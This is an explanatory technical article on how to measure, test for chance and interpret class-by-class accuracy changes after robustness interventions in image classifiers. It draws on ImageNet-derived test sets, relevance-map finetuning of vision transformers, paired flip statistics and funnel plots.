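# Class-by-class effects of robustness interventions in image classification: how to measure them, separate them from chance and read them for causes

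## Class accuracy, robustness interventions and the test sets

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list of classes, such as lemon, snowplow or violin. Researchers judge a classifier on a test set, which consists of labelled images that were not used in its training. They usually report accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice matches the label. Class accuracy is the same share calculated only on the images of one class. If a test set contains 50 lemons and the classifier labels 40 of them correctly, its class accuracy for lemon is 80%. Statisticians call this the recall of the class.

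A classifier that does well on images like its training images may do badly on others. A difference between the training and test images is called a distribution shift. Pencil sketches are a shift for a network trained on photographs, and overturned chairs are a shift for one trained only on upright chairs. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, take robustness to mean the ability to keep accuracy high under distribution shifts. A robustness intervention is any change made for that purpose to the training data, the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the network's weights or its finetuning (a short extra round of training on an already trained network). A common example is training on random crops of each picture. Another is adversarial training, in which an algorithm slightly alters the training pictures in whatever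 way raises the network's error most, and the network learns from the altered versions. The same measurements suit pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller.

Most studies of robustness interventions report average accuracy before and after. The class change is one class's accuracy after the intervention minus its accuracy before, in percentage points. It can differ greatly from the change in average accuracy. In this invented example, each class has 100 test images, and the intervention makes the classifier rely less on backgrounds.

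| Class | Right before | Right after | Class change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Snowplow | 85 | 73 | −12 |
| Violin | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| All 300 images | 225 (75%) | 225 (75%) | 0 |

The error rate for snowplows rose from 15% to 27%, but a reader who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the intervention did nothing.

Overall accuracy is a weighted mean of the class accuracies,

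$$A=\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,a_c ,$$

where $a_c$ is the accuracy of class $c$, $n_c$ the number of its test images and $N$ the size of the whole test set. When all classes have the same number of images, this is the plain mean over classes. When they do not, the big classes dominate. Suppose the lemon class in the example had 300 images instead of 100, with every class accuracy as before. Overall accuracy would then rise from 69.0% to 73.8%, although the plain mean over classes would stay at 75%. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) takes the point to its limit: if 99% of the test images belong to one class, a classifier that gives every image that label scores 99%. So it pays to know the class sizes before reading any result.

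### The test sets and their class sizes

Much of the work on robustness starts from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its dataset card on Hugging Face, *imagenet 1k*, lists 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers use the validation images as the standard test set. Several later test sets keep ImageNet's class names but change the pictures, so researchers can test a network trained on ImageNet on all of them without retraining it.

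ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these. Its makers repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 10,000 images, ten for each class.

ImageNet-Sketch replaces the photographs with drawings. According to the dataset's page, *ImageNet Sketch*, its makers searched Google for black-and-white sketches of each class, took 100 results and removed the unsuitable ones by hand. They wanted 50 images per class, and where fewer remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. The page gives a total of 50,000 images, but TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 50,889. The copies matter more than this discrepancy, because a mirrored sketch is hardly a new test of the classifier, so a class padded with copies provides less evidence than its number of images suggests.

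Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if the networks labelled any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 examples of each particular confusion, such as Persian cat taken for lynx, and then chose clear, single-class images by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads fell to 8,925 after the filter, 1,452 after the cap and 80 in the finished set. Hundreds more dragonfly images would have qualified if the team had had time to select them. Class sizes in ImageNet-A therefore depend on the filtering and the time available for hand selection, and they vary a good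 deal, with only 11 images for breastplate.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes ImageNet-R as 30,000 paintings, embroideries, sketches and other renditions of another selection of 200 classes. For ObjectNet, paid online workers photographed objects with a phone app, varying the background and angle. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) gives the full set as 50,000 images in 313 classes, of which 113 match ImageNet classes. Only the images in matching classes are useful for testing an ImageNet classifier. An earlier reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), counted 18,574 of these, with between 55 and 284 per class.

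The two CIFAR sets are separate from this family, with their own short class lists and training data. Their images are 32 pixels on a side. They are convenient because the test classes within each set are equal in size and fairly large. *The Hidden Influence of Latent Feature Magnitude When Learning with Imbalanced Data* (2024) lists 1,000 test images per class for CIFAR-10, and *Rethinking Class-Incremental Learning from a Dynamic Imbalanced Learning Perspective* (2024) lists 100 per class for CIFAR-100.

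| Test set | Images | Classes | Images per class | Smallest / largest class | Effect of one image on class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | equal | 2 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | equal | 10 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | about 50 | nominally equal, some padded with copies | about 2 points |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | 37.5 on average | 11 or fewer / 80 or more | 9 points for breastplate, 1.3 for dragonfly |
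| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | 150 on average | uneven | 0.7 points in an average class |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 113 | 164 on average | 55 / 284 | 1.8 to 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | equal | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | equal | 1 point |

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R come with one folder per class, so counting the images in each folder gives the exact sizes of the smallest and largest classes. A class-level analysis of either set should start with this count.

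### A method that turns the model away from the background

Photographs of cows tend to contain green pasture, so a network can learn to label an image "cow" when it detects grass. Chefer and colleagues found that the vision transformers they examined relied on backgrounds in this way. One model classified a lemon as a golf ball because of the grass behind it, and another classified a bus in the snow as a snowplow. They corrected this by finetuning the models until they relied on the object.

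A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one extra token, the classification token. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, where each token takes in information from the others according to a table of weights called the attention map. Each layer has several of these maps side by side, known as heads. After the last layer, the model predicts the label from the classification token.

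A relevance map assigns every patch a number that estimates how much the patch contributed to the score of a given class. To compute it, Chefer and colleagues take the attention map $\mathbf{A}$ of a layer and the gradient $\nabla\mathbf{A}$, which measures how far the class score would move if each attention weight moved a little. They multiply the two entry by entry, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

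$$\bar{\mathbf{A}}=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla \mathbf{A}\odot \mathbf{A})^+\big].$$

The running total $\mathbf{R}$ starts as the identity matrix, in which each token is relevant only to itself. Each layer then updates $\mathbf{R}$ to $\mathbf{R}+\bar{\mathbf{A}}\mathbf{R}$. The relevance map is the classification token's row of $\mathbf{R}$, laid out over the image.

Ordinarily such a map serves to explain a finished model. Chefer and colleagues made it a target of training, with the help of a mask $\mathbf{S}$ that marks which parts of the picture belong to the object. Their loss has three parts:

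- The background loss is the mean squared difference between the relevance of the background and 0. It pushes relevance off the surroundings.
- The foreground loss is the mean squared difference between the relevance of the object and 1. It counters a different fault, in which the model bases its answer on a few scattered patches of the object.
- The confidence loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and its own top prediction, so it rewards the model for growing surer of the answer it already gives. Its job is to stop the output from drifting away from the original model's.

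The weights on these parts are far from equal. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}=0.8\,(2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}})+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}},$$

which gives the background loss a weight of 1.6, the foreground loss 0.24 and the confidence loss 0.2. Chefer and colleagues kept the foreground weight low partly because over-reliance on background was the commoner fault, and partly because a target of 1 everywhere on the object would keep the model from concentrating on telling details. None of the three parts needs the true label in principle, since the confidence loss uses the predicted class and the relevance map can do the same.

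The training set has only 1,500 images, 3 from each of 500 ImageNet classes and none from the other 500. The masks came either from human annotators or from TokenCut, an automatic method for locating objects. The researchers finetuned for 50 passes over the data and, as a rule of thumb, used the highest learning rate that lowered accuracy by no more than 2 to 3 points on a separate set of 414 images. They had therefore accepted in advance a modest loss of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

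### The average results

Chefer and colleagues applied the method to seven models: two sizes of the original vision transformer (ViT), three of a variant called AugReg and two of DeiT, a version designed for efficient training. ViT-B is the base-sized original. The accuracies with human-made masks, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test set | ViT-B before | ViT-B after | Change | Mean change, seven models |
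|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 81.5 | 80.3 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.1 | 70.0 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4 | 36.2 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8 | 36.3 | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1 | 42.2 | +7.1 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0 | 24.1 | +8.1 | +5.8 |

The gains are largest on photographs with real and often misleading surroundings, and small on drawings. Chefer and colleagues attribute the small gains to the plain backgrounds of most art and sketches. The automatic masks worked about as well as the human ones. The average gains look reliable. Three runs of ViT-B, each trained on a different random set of 500 classes, gave 23.6% on ImageNet-A with a standard deviation of 0.7, far above the starting 16.0%. Removing one part of the loss at a time showed where the effect came from. Without the background loss, ViT-B reached only 19.1% on ImageNet-A but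 kept its full 81.5% on ImageNet. Without the confidence loss, it fell to 77.8% on ImageNet and reached 17.9% on ImageNet-A.

Absolute scores need more careful reading than changes in score. Chefer and colleagues report 12.9% on ImageNet-A for the unmodified DeiT-B, while Hendrycks and colleagues report 28.2% for a DeiT of the same size. The scores probably differ because the models were allowed different sets of answers. A model choosing among only the 200 classes of ImageNet-A has fewer ways to go wrong than one choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The set of allowed answers affects class accuracies as much as averages, so it has to be the same before and after the intervention.

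The averages hide differences like those in the toy example, even between large groups of classes. On ImageNet, ViT-B's accuracy stayed at 82.0% on the 500 classes that had supplied finetuning images and fell from 81.0% to 78.6% on the rest. The base-sized AugReg model showed the opposite pattern, dropping from 83.8% to 81.2% on the training classes and staying at 85.0% on the others, so the method does not consistently protect the classes it trains on. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B gained 8.1 points on each group.

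These scores are now out of date. Among the models that Volkov and colleagues tested in 2026, the vision transformer EVA-02 reached 91.3% on ImageNet with the original labels and DINOv3 reached 86.5%, though on a slightly reduced set of 48,114 images. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%, less than the 2022 ViT-B. Scores on ImageNet-A have also improved somewhat. In a survey of 962 models, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that 801 scored below 30% on it, but that scores rise quickly once a model passes 80% on ImageNet itself.

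The test sets have nonetheless stayed in use longer than the models. Volkov and colleagues note that ImageNet accuracy is still the most widely reported figure in visual recognition, despite known label errors, and researchers need that figure to compare a new model with older ones. Other fields have also adopted the harder sets. *One Adapter for All* (2026), on models that learn new classes in stages, uses ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and CIFAR-100 as standard benchmarks. The ImageNet test sets are useful for class-level work because they share a class list, so researchers can follow the same class from ordinary photographs to drawings to deliberately hard cases.

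Chefer and colleagues published bar charts of the changes in class accuracy for ViT-B on seven test sets. The charts for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R include every class, and those for the 1,000-class sets show the 50 classes that gained most and the 50 that lost most. Some of the bars are long, but on ImageNet-V2 each one is based on ten photographs, and the classes shown are the extremes out of a thousand. It is therefore unclear which of these changes are real and which are due to chance.

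## How far a class's accuracy moves by chance

A class accuracy is an estimate. ImageNet-V2 contains ten photographs of lemons, and the same classifier would probably have scored differently on ten others. This variation is called image-sampling noise. It follows a simple formula, which an analyst can use to work out how large a change in a class's accuracy has to be before it means much. For a class with only ten images, the change has to be large.

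### The noise in one class accuracy

Suppose a classifier would label a share $p$ of all possible lemon photographs correctly. Count each test image as 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if it does not. One such count has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. If the $n$ test images are independent draws, their sum has variance $np(1-p)$. Class accuracy is the sum divided by $n$, so its variance is $p(1-p)/n$, and the standard error is the square root of that:

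$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For a class with a true accuracy of 75%, this gives the following.

| Images in the class | One image is worth | Standard error of class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 13.7 points |
| 50 | 2 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |

In the larger classes, about two thirds of possible test sets would put the measured accuracy within one standard error of the true accuracy, and about 95% would put it within two. With ten images, accuracy moves in steps of ten percentage points, so the classifier cannot score exactly 75%. It would get all ten right in about 6% of test sets and five or fewer right in about 8%, so it could look perfect or mediocre on lemons depending on the photographs.

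Because of the square root in the formula, a hundred times as many images make the estimate only ten times as precise. Abraham de Moivre published this result in 1730, and Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, collects cases in which people lost money by not knowing it. The oldest concerns the English mint, which from 1150 weighed its gold coins in batches of about a hundred. The errors of a hundred coins partly cancel, so the error of a batch is typically only ten times that of one coin. But the rules allowed a batch to miss its proper weight by one part in 400, as if the errors simply added up. This allowance was so wide that someone at the mint could pick out the heavy coins, melt them down and keep the surplus gold without failing the test. According to Wainer, the mistake lasted almost 600 years.

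The formula also assumes that the images are independent, which they often are not. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) used 4,160 photographs of only 172 pieces of rubbish. A classifier that fails on one photograph of a crushed can will probably fail on others of the same can, so the researchers estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole objects instead of single images. A similar concern arises in *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), which uses vibrations in an optical fibre to identify events such as shaking. With 120 test images per class, the standard errors range from 0.87 to 2.53 points, as the formula gives for class accuracies of about 99% and 92%. The researchers treat their intervals as lower bounds because images from one recording session may resemble each other.

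This problem is easy to quantify in the padded classes of ImageNet-Sketch. A class might have 30 different sketches and mirrored copies of 20 of them. If the classifier always gives a copy the same answer as its original, accuracy on the 50 images is as noisy as accuracy on about 28 independent ones.

### The noise in a class change

The change in a class's accuracy after an intervention varies less by chance when both models are tested on the same images than when each is tested on its own set. With separate sets, the two variances would add up, and for a class at 75% accuracy the standard deviation of the change would be 19 points with ten images per set and almost 9 with fifty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains the gain in precision for language models answering the same questions. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so much of the chance variation from the choice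 of items cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The paper recommends paired comparisons wherever practicable, since they add precision without requiring more data.

For a classifier the paired calculation is short. Call a test image a flip if it is right under one model and wrong under the other. An image that flips from wrong to right adds 1 to the net count, one that flips from right to wrong subtracts 1, and all others add nothing. Let $g$ be the probability of a gain, $l$ the probability of a loss and $f=g+l$ the flip rate. Each image then contributes $g-l$ on average, with variance $f-(g-l)^2$. If the intervention makes no real difference to the class, $g$ equals $l$, the second term disappears, and the class change has standard deviation

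$$\text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}} .$$

Only the flips matter, because an image that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't change the difference in their accuracy. The class's accuracy therefore no longer appears in the formula.

| Images in the class | Separate images, accuracy 75% | Same images, 10% flips | Same images, 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
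| 100 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

*Standard deviation of a class change, in points, when the true change is zero.*

Pairing roughly halves the noise at a flip rate of 10%, but chance still typically moves a ten-image class's accuracy by one image.

Real data agree with the formula. *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) compared a reference network with a compact version meant for phones on 16,363 photographs of healthy and diseased plants. Only the reference network was right on 105 images, and only the compact one on 97, a flip rate of 1.2%. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.087 points for the difference in overall accuracy, and so a 95% interval of about ±0.17 points. The paper used a bootstrap instead, which draws new test sets at random from the old one, with repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. Its interval runs from −0.21 to +0.12, or 0.165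 points on each side.

The formula needs another term for language models, because many of them choose words partly at random and can answer the same question differently when asked again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this prediction noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. A trained image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so the formula can compare two fixed networks without the extra term, but it does not cover run-to-run noise, the variation between networks trained by the same recipe.

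### The breastplate class

Chefer and colleagues name pool table and breastplate as the two ImageNet-A classes that their finetuning harmed most. ViT-B classified two of the 11 breastplate images correctly before finetuning and incorrectly afterwards. If no breastplate image flipped the other way, the class lost 2/11, or 18 points. At a flip rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the change in accuracy for 11 images is 9.5 points, so a loss of this size is just under two standard deviations. With 200 classes in the test set, some will move that far by chance. Chefer and colleagues note that classes with few test images sometimes show larger changes "due to statistical reasons".

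The assumed flip rate of 10% is plausible here. ViT-B gained 8.1 points on average, and each point of net gain requires at least one point of flips, so its flip rate is at least 8.1%. Because a typical class improved, breastplate's change also looks somewhat worse compared with the average gain than with zero.

Breastplate is also one of the two most harmed classes on ImageNet-V2, where every class has ten images, so class size cannot explain the ranking. If chance alone had picked the two worst of 200 classes in one set and the two worst of 1,000 in the other, the lists would share a class about once in 250 times. This agreement across different photographs is better evidence of a real effect on breastplate than the 18-point drop alone. It does not show that the model got worse at recognising armour, because the model labelled some of the images it newly got wrong as cuirass, a separate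 ImageNet class for a breastplate joined to a backplate.

### What ranking does to the noise

Charts of gaining and losing classes usually start by ranking classes by their change in accuracy, which tends to pick out classes with large chance changes. If an intervention with no effect on any class is tested on 1,000 classes of 50 images each, at a flip rate of 10%, most classes will change by a few points. The largest gain will most often be 14 or 16 points. The top 50 classes will average about +9 points and the bottom 50 about −9. A bar chart of these 100 classes would look much like evidence that the intervention helps some classes and harms others.

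Chance moves accuracy more in ImageNet-V2, which has only ten images per class. Under the same assumptions, about 60 of the 1,000 classes would gain 20 points or more by chance, and about eight would gain 30 or more. A chart of the 50 "most benefited" classes could therefore show a gain of at least 20 points for every class even if the intervention helped none of them. These chance gains are smaller at lower flip rates. At a flip rate of 5%, the standard deviation falls by about 30%.

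When class sizes differ, ranking classes by their change in accuracy also sorts them by size. In an experiment with 100 classes of 10 images and 100 classes of 100 images, again with 10% flips and no true effect, about 27 of the small classes will gain at least 10 points, because that requires a net gain of only one image. A large class needs a net gain of ten images, and in six experiments out of seven no large class will gain that many. The top 20 and bottom 20 will therefore consist almost entirely of small classes.

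The same pattern appears in many other places. In Wainer's best-known example, the US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated. So are the counties with the highest rates, which often border them, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. In a county of 100 people, a single death from kidney cancer is enough to move the county from among the lowest rates in the country to among the highest.

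In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, American foundations paid to split large schools into smaller ones, partly because small schools were so common among the best performers. They had not checked whether small schools were also common among the worst. Wainer and a colleague looked at reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with a fifth grade. Six of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference, but so were nine of the 50 worst.

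Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, worked out how strong the effect is. They assume that the true values of the counties vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and that single measurements within a county vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that the observed mean of a county with $n$ measurements exceeds a threshold $c$ is then

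$$\Pr(\bar y>c)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-c}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For any threshold above the mean, this probability falls as $n$ grows. Their example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. A survey of the mid-Atlantic states had measured 5,677 homes in 274 counties, with between 1 and 261 homes per county. Gelman and Price took these sample sizes and the estimated $\sigma$ and $\tau$, then set the threshold so that it would catch a tenth of the counties on average. By their formula, a county with one measured home has a 20% chance of appearing among the highest, a county with six homes about 10%, and the county with 261 homes about 7%. No county in this calculation is any more likely than another to have high radon. The differences come from the sample sizes alone.

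The formula also applies to changes in class accuracy if $f$ replaces $\sigma^2$. Suppose an intervention's real effects across classes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, and 10% of images flip. A class with ten images then has a 17% chance of showing a gain above 10 points, ignoring the fact that its accuracy can only change in steps of 10 points. The chance falls to 3% with 50 images and to less than 0.1% with 1,000. Even when the effects are real, the biggest bars therefore come mainly from classes with few images.

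The classes with the most extreme changes also tend to show smaller changes on new images. An observed change combines a true change and noise, and the top classes rank high partly because their noise was positive. On new images, the true change remains but the noise is different and averages zero. In the experiment without any effect, the 50 classes that averaged +9 would average 0 on another 50 photographs each. If real effects exist and vary across classes as much as the noise does, the top classes will keep about half of their apparent gain. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average.

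People who do not expect the fall tend to invent causes for it. Wainer mentions small hospitals that are praised for an excellent year and then slip towards the average, which commentators blame on overload brought by fame. A researcher could make the same mistake with a second finetuning run or a second test set, and conclude that the first version was unusually good at recognising lemons. Because ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 share a class list, one can check for this by choosing the 50 classes with the largest gains on ImageNet and measuring their average change on ImageNet-V2. The drop in the average gain shows how much chance affected the choice of classes, although differences between the two sets may cause some of it.

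### Funnel plots

Hospital statisticians had to deal with this problem early because a wrong ranking could ruin a hospital's reputation. In *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) examined a league table of death rates in 152 English hospital trusts. Of the 20 trusts named as best or worst, 13 had fewer than 65,000 admissions a year, though only 45% of all trusts were that small. None of the 27 trusts with 110,000 admissions or more was among the 20.

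*Benchmarking survival outcomes* recounts that the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed funnel plots as an alternative to league tables, and that they have since become the standard way to evaluate quality of care. A funnel plot is a scatter plot with each unit's size on the horizontal axis and its result on the vertical. Two curves show how far from the average the result for a unit of each size could fall by chance. The curves are far apart on the left, where units are small, and move closer to the average towards the right. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* sets one pair of curves at 95% and a wider pair at 99.8%, with limits of the form $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the overall rate.

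For class changes, the centre line is the average change across classes, which avoids blaming a single class for a shift that all of them share. The curves follow from the flip formula. When the average change is small, the limits are about

$$\bar d\pm z\sqrt{f/n},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average change, $f$ the flip rate over the whole test set, and $z$ is 1.96 for the 95% limits and 3.09 for the 99.8% limits. At 10% flips the limits are as follows.

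| Images in the class | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±19.6 points | ±30.9 points |
| 50 | ±8.8 points | ±13.8 points |
| 100 | ±6.2 points | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 points | ±3.1 points |

If the points fill the funnel evenly and only about one in twenty lies outside the inner curves, chance is enough to explain the spread. Tu and Gilthorpe simulated 1,000 hospitals with an identical death rate of 5%, and a few still landed outside the 95% limits. If many more than one in twenty lie outside, as happened with the real hospitals, something besides chance is also contributing to the spread. A class outside the curves is worth investigating, but deciding which of a thousand classes have really changed takes a formal test that allows for the number of classes.

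The limits are unreliable where counts are smallest. Manktelow and Seaton (2012), in *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits*, point out that limits for counted events cannot have an exact false-alarm rate, because counts move in whole steps. For example, in a ten-image class with 10% flips and no true effect, accuracy moves by 20 points or more in 12% of cases and by 30 points or more in 1.6%, so no limit gives a rate of 5%. The nominal 5% limit of 19.6 points flags more than twice as many unaffected classes of this size as it should.

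Using a common flip rate for all classes is also a simplification. The common limits are too wide for classes on which both models are nearly perfect, because these have few flips, and too narrow for difficult classes, which have many. If the classes outside the funnel are mostly difficult ones, this is the first explanation to suspect. Gelman and Price also caution that at the large-sample end of the plot, even a small true difference is statistically significant. A change of 3 points can put a class with 1,000 images outside the limits, and that change may be real but too small to matter.

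Funnel plots are most useful for test sets whose classes differ in size, such as ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. In the standard ImageNet validation set, every class has 50 images, so the points all line up in a single column. Class size cannot distort the ranking there, but chance affects which classes rank highest and lowest just as much.

### Do small classes lose more?

The measured changes for small classes scatter more widely in both directions. This follows from the formula and would happen even if the intervention did nothing. It is easy to confuse with the claim that small classes lose more accuracy on average, which is about the model and may be true in one case and false in another. On a funnel plot, the wider scatter produces the funnel shape, while a greater average loss for small classes would make the centre line slope.

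Wainer's schools include an example of each. In the fifth grade, small schools were overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, but average scores barely changed with school size. In the eleventh grade, small schools were again overrepresented at both ends, but pupils in larger schools did better on average. Wainer finds this plausible, since a very small high school cannot offer as many subjects or specialised teachers. A list of the 50 worst schools would have included many small ones in both grades, so the two cases can only be distinguished by the average over all small schools.

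*CropCop* makes the second claim about plant diseases. It compares a reference network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, with a compact one, a MobileNetV4 with weights stored as 8-bit numbers. The compact network was meant to save space rather than to be more robust, but the question about classes is the same. The dataset has 120 classes, the largest about 150 times the size of the smallest. Ahmed and Abbas grouped the classes by number of training images and averaged the class changes within each group.

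| Training images per class | Classes | Mean class change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 17 | −2.1 | −5.7 to +1.3 |
| 100–199 | 12 | −2.8 | −5.7 to +0.1 |
| 200–499 | 38 | +0.3 | −0.3 to +0.9 |
| 500–999 | 30 | −0.1 | −0.3 to +0.1 |
| 1,000 or more | 23 | +0.1 | −0.1 to +0.4 |

They conclude that classes with few training images lose more accuracy than the others. The group means point that way, and means are the right measure because gains and losses within a group can cancel. But the intervals for both small groups include zero. The 17 smallest classes have only 233 test images in total, and one of these classes, healthy roses, has four, so a single error lowers its accuracy by 25 points. Pooling the two small groups gives a mean change of −2.4 points, with an approximate interval from −4.8 to just below zero. This suggests a loss, but the evidence is weaker than it looks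 because the decision to pool came after seeing the two separate results.

The results for individual classes add little evidence. Ahmed and Abbas rank the classes by their drop in F1, a score that combines the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Healthy guava fruit has the third-largest drop, from 1.00 to 0.86. The class has only seven test images, so the drop comes from one missed guava and one other image wrongly labeled as a healthy guava. Ahmed and Abbas warn that the ranking is only descriptive because so few test images are involved.

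The widths of their intervals imply that roughly 6 or 7% of the images in the small classes flipped, compared with 1.2% in the whole test set. Accuracy in the small classes varies more because they have fewer test images and because each image is more likely to flip. The flips need not be mostly losses.

The type of label may explain the losses better than class size does. Eleven classes have "fruit" in their names, such as diseased banana fruit, and these broad categories cover varied pictures. Their mean class accuracy fell by 7.0 points, with an interval from −12.4 to −1.7. Ten of the eleven have fewer than 200 training images, and those ten make up over a third of the 29 classes in the two small groups. Multiplying the published means by the numbers of classes gives a total loss of about 77 points for the eleven fruit classes and about 70 for all 29 small classes. The 19 small classes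 without fruit in their names therefore barely changed on average.

The data cannot separate the effect of fruit from that of class size, because there are hardly any large fruit classes to compare with the small ones. Ahmed and Abbas also picked out the fruit labels after looking at the errors, and they call the result exploratory. Removing any group because it did badly would make the remaining results look better. The study also has only one training run of each network, so a second run might have harmed other classes.

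Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so halving the uncertainty for the two small groups would take about 2,400 test images instead of the present 599. That would show whether this particular compact network loses more accuracy on these classes, but not whether a shortage of training images is the reason, because the classes with few training images in *CropCop* also have vague labels and, as in most datasets, few test images.

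Deliberately changing the number of training images avoids the problem. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), researchers trained models on photographs of Kenyan wildlife, using either equal or unequal numbers of images per species. In the unequal set, the rarest animal, the warthog, had 2% as many images as the impala. Compared with training on equal numbers, training on unequal numbers raised accuracy for six classes, including impala, plains zebra and elephant, and lowered it for six others, including buffalo, camel and warthog, generally by around 5 to 10 points. Because each species is compared with itself, the result cannot come from warthogs being harder to recognise than impalas. The experiment shows that scarce training data lowers accuracy on a class, but not that a later intervention reduces accuracy more for such classes than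 for others.

Adding the intervention to that design would answer the question. A researcher could take ten of the large classes in *CropCop*, cut their training images to 60 each, leave their test images alone, and train the reference and compact networks on both the full and the reduced data. If small training sets are the cause, the compact network should lose more accuracy on these ten classes with the reduced data than with the full data. With at least 350 test images in each class and a flip rate of 6%, the image-sampling noise in the average change would be about 0.4 points, so a loss of 2.4 points would clearly exceed it. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the loss also exceeds run-to-run noise.

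## Setting up the comparison: paired images, repeated runs and a null comparison

Whether a study needs repeated training runs depends on its claims. Suppose an intervention lowers accuracy on 100 snowplow photographs from 85% to 73%. A claim about this drop may be about the two trained models or the recipe that produced them. It may also be about those 100 photographs or snowplows in general.

| The claim is about | Image-sampling noise | Run-to-run noise |
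|---|---|---|
| These two models on these images | does not matter | does not matter |
| These two models on new images | matters | does not matter |
| The recipe on these images | does not matter | matters |
| The recipe on new images | matters | matters |

A museum that will only use the two models to label the same 100 photographs needs no statistics, because the loss of 12 images is a fact about those photographs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the similar case of a driving theory test whose questions are all published. A city that has bought one of the networks to spot snowplows on its cameras needs to know how that network will do on new images, but not how a retrained one would do. A paper that recommends a training method makes the widest claim, because its readers will train their own networks and use their own photographs.

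### How the two kinds of noise combine

The variance of a class change is the sum of a part from the images and a part from the runs. If the researchers train $R$ networks with each recipe and average the results, the standard deviation of the class change is

$$\text{SD}=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}} .$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the variation between runs on one set of images, and $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ is the variation between sets of images that would remain after averaging over infinitely many runs. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ is 4.5 points and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 3 points. The standard deviation is then 5.4 points with one run, 4.6 with ten and 4.5 with a thousand.

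More runs cannot bring the figure below 4.5 because every network is tested on the same photographs. If the 50 snowplows in the test set are unusually hard for the new recipe, they are hard for all ten networks trained with it, and the average of the ten is off by the same amount. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* applies this to training curves, which plot accuracy as training proceeds. Each point on a curve comes from the same questions, so the plot contains no information about the equivalent of image noise, even when one model looks convincingly better because it stays ahead of its rival at every step.

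Adding images often helps more than adding runs. Doubling the class to 100 images lowers the image noise to 3.2 points. Even if the run noise stayed at 3 points, a single run would have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, slightly lower than that of ten runs on the original 50 images.

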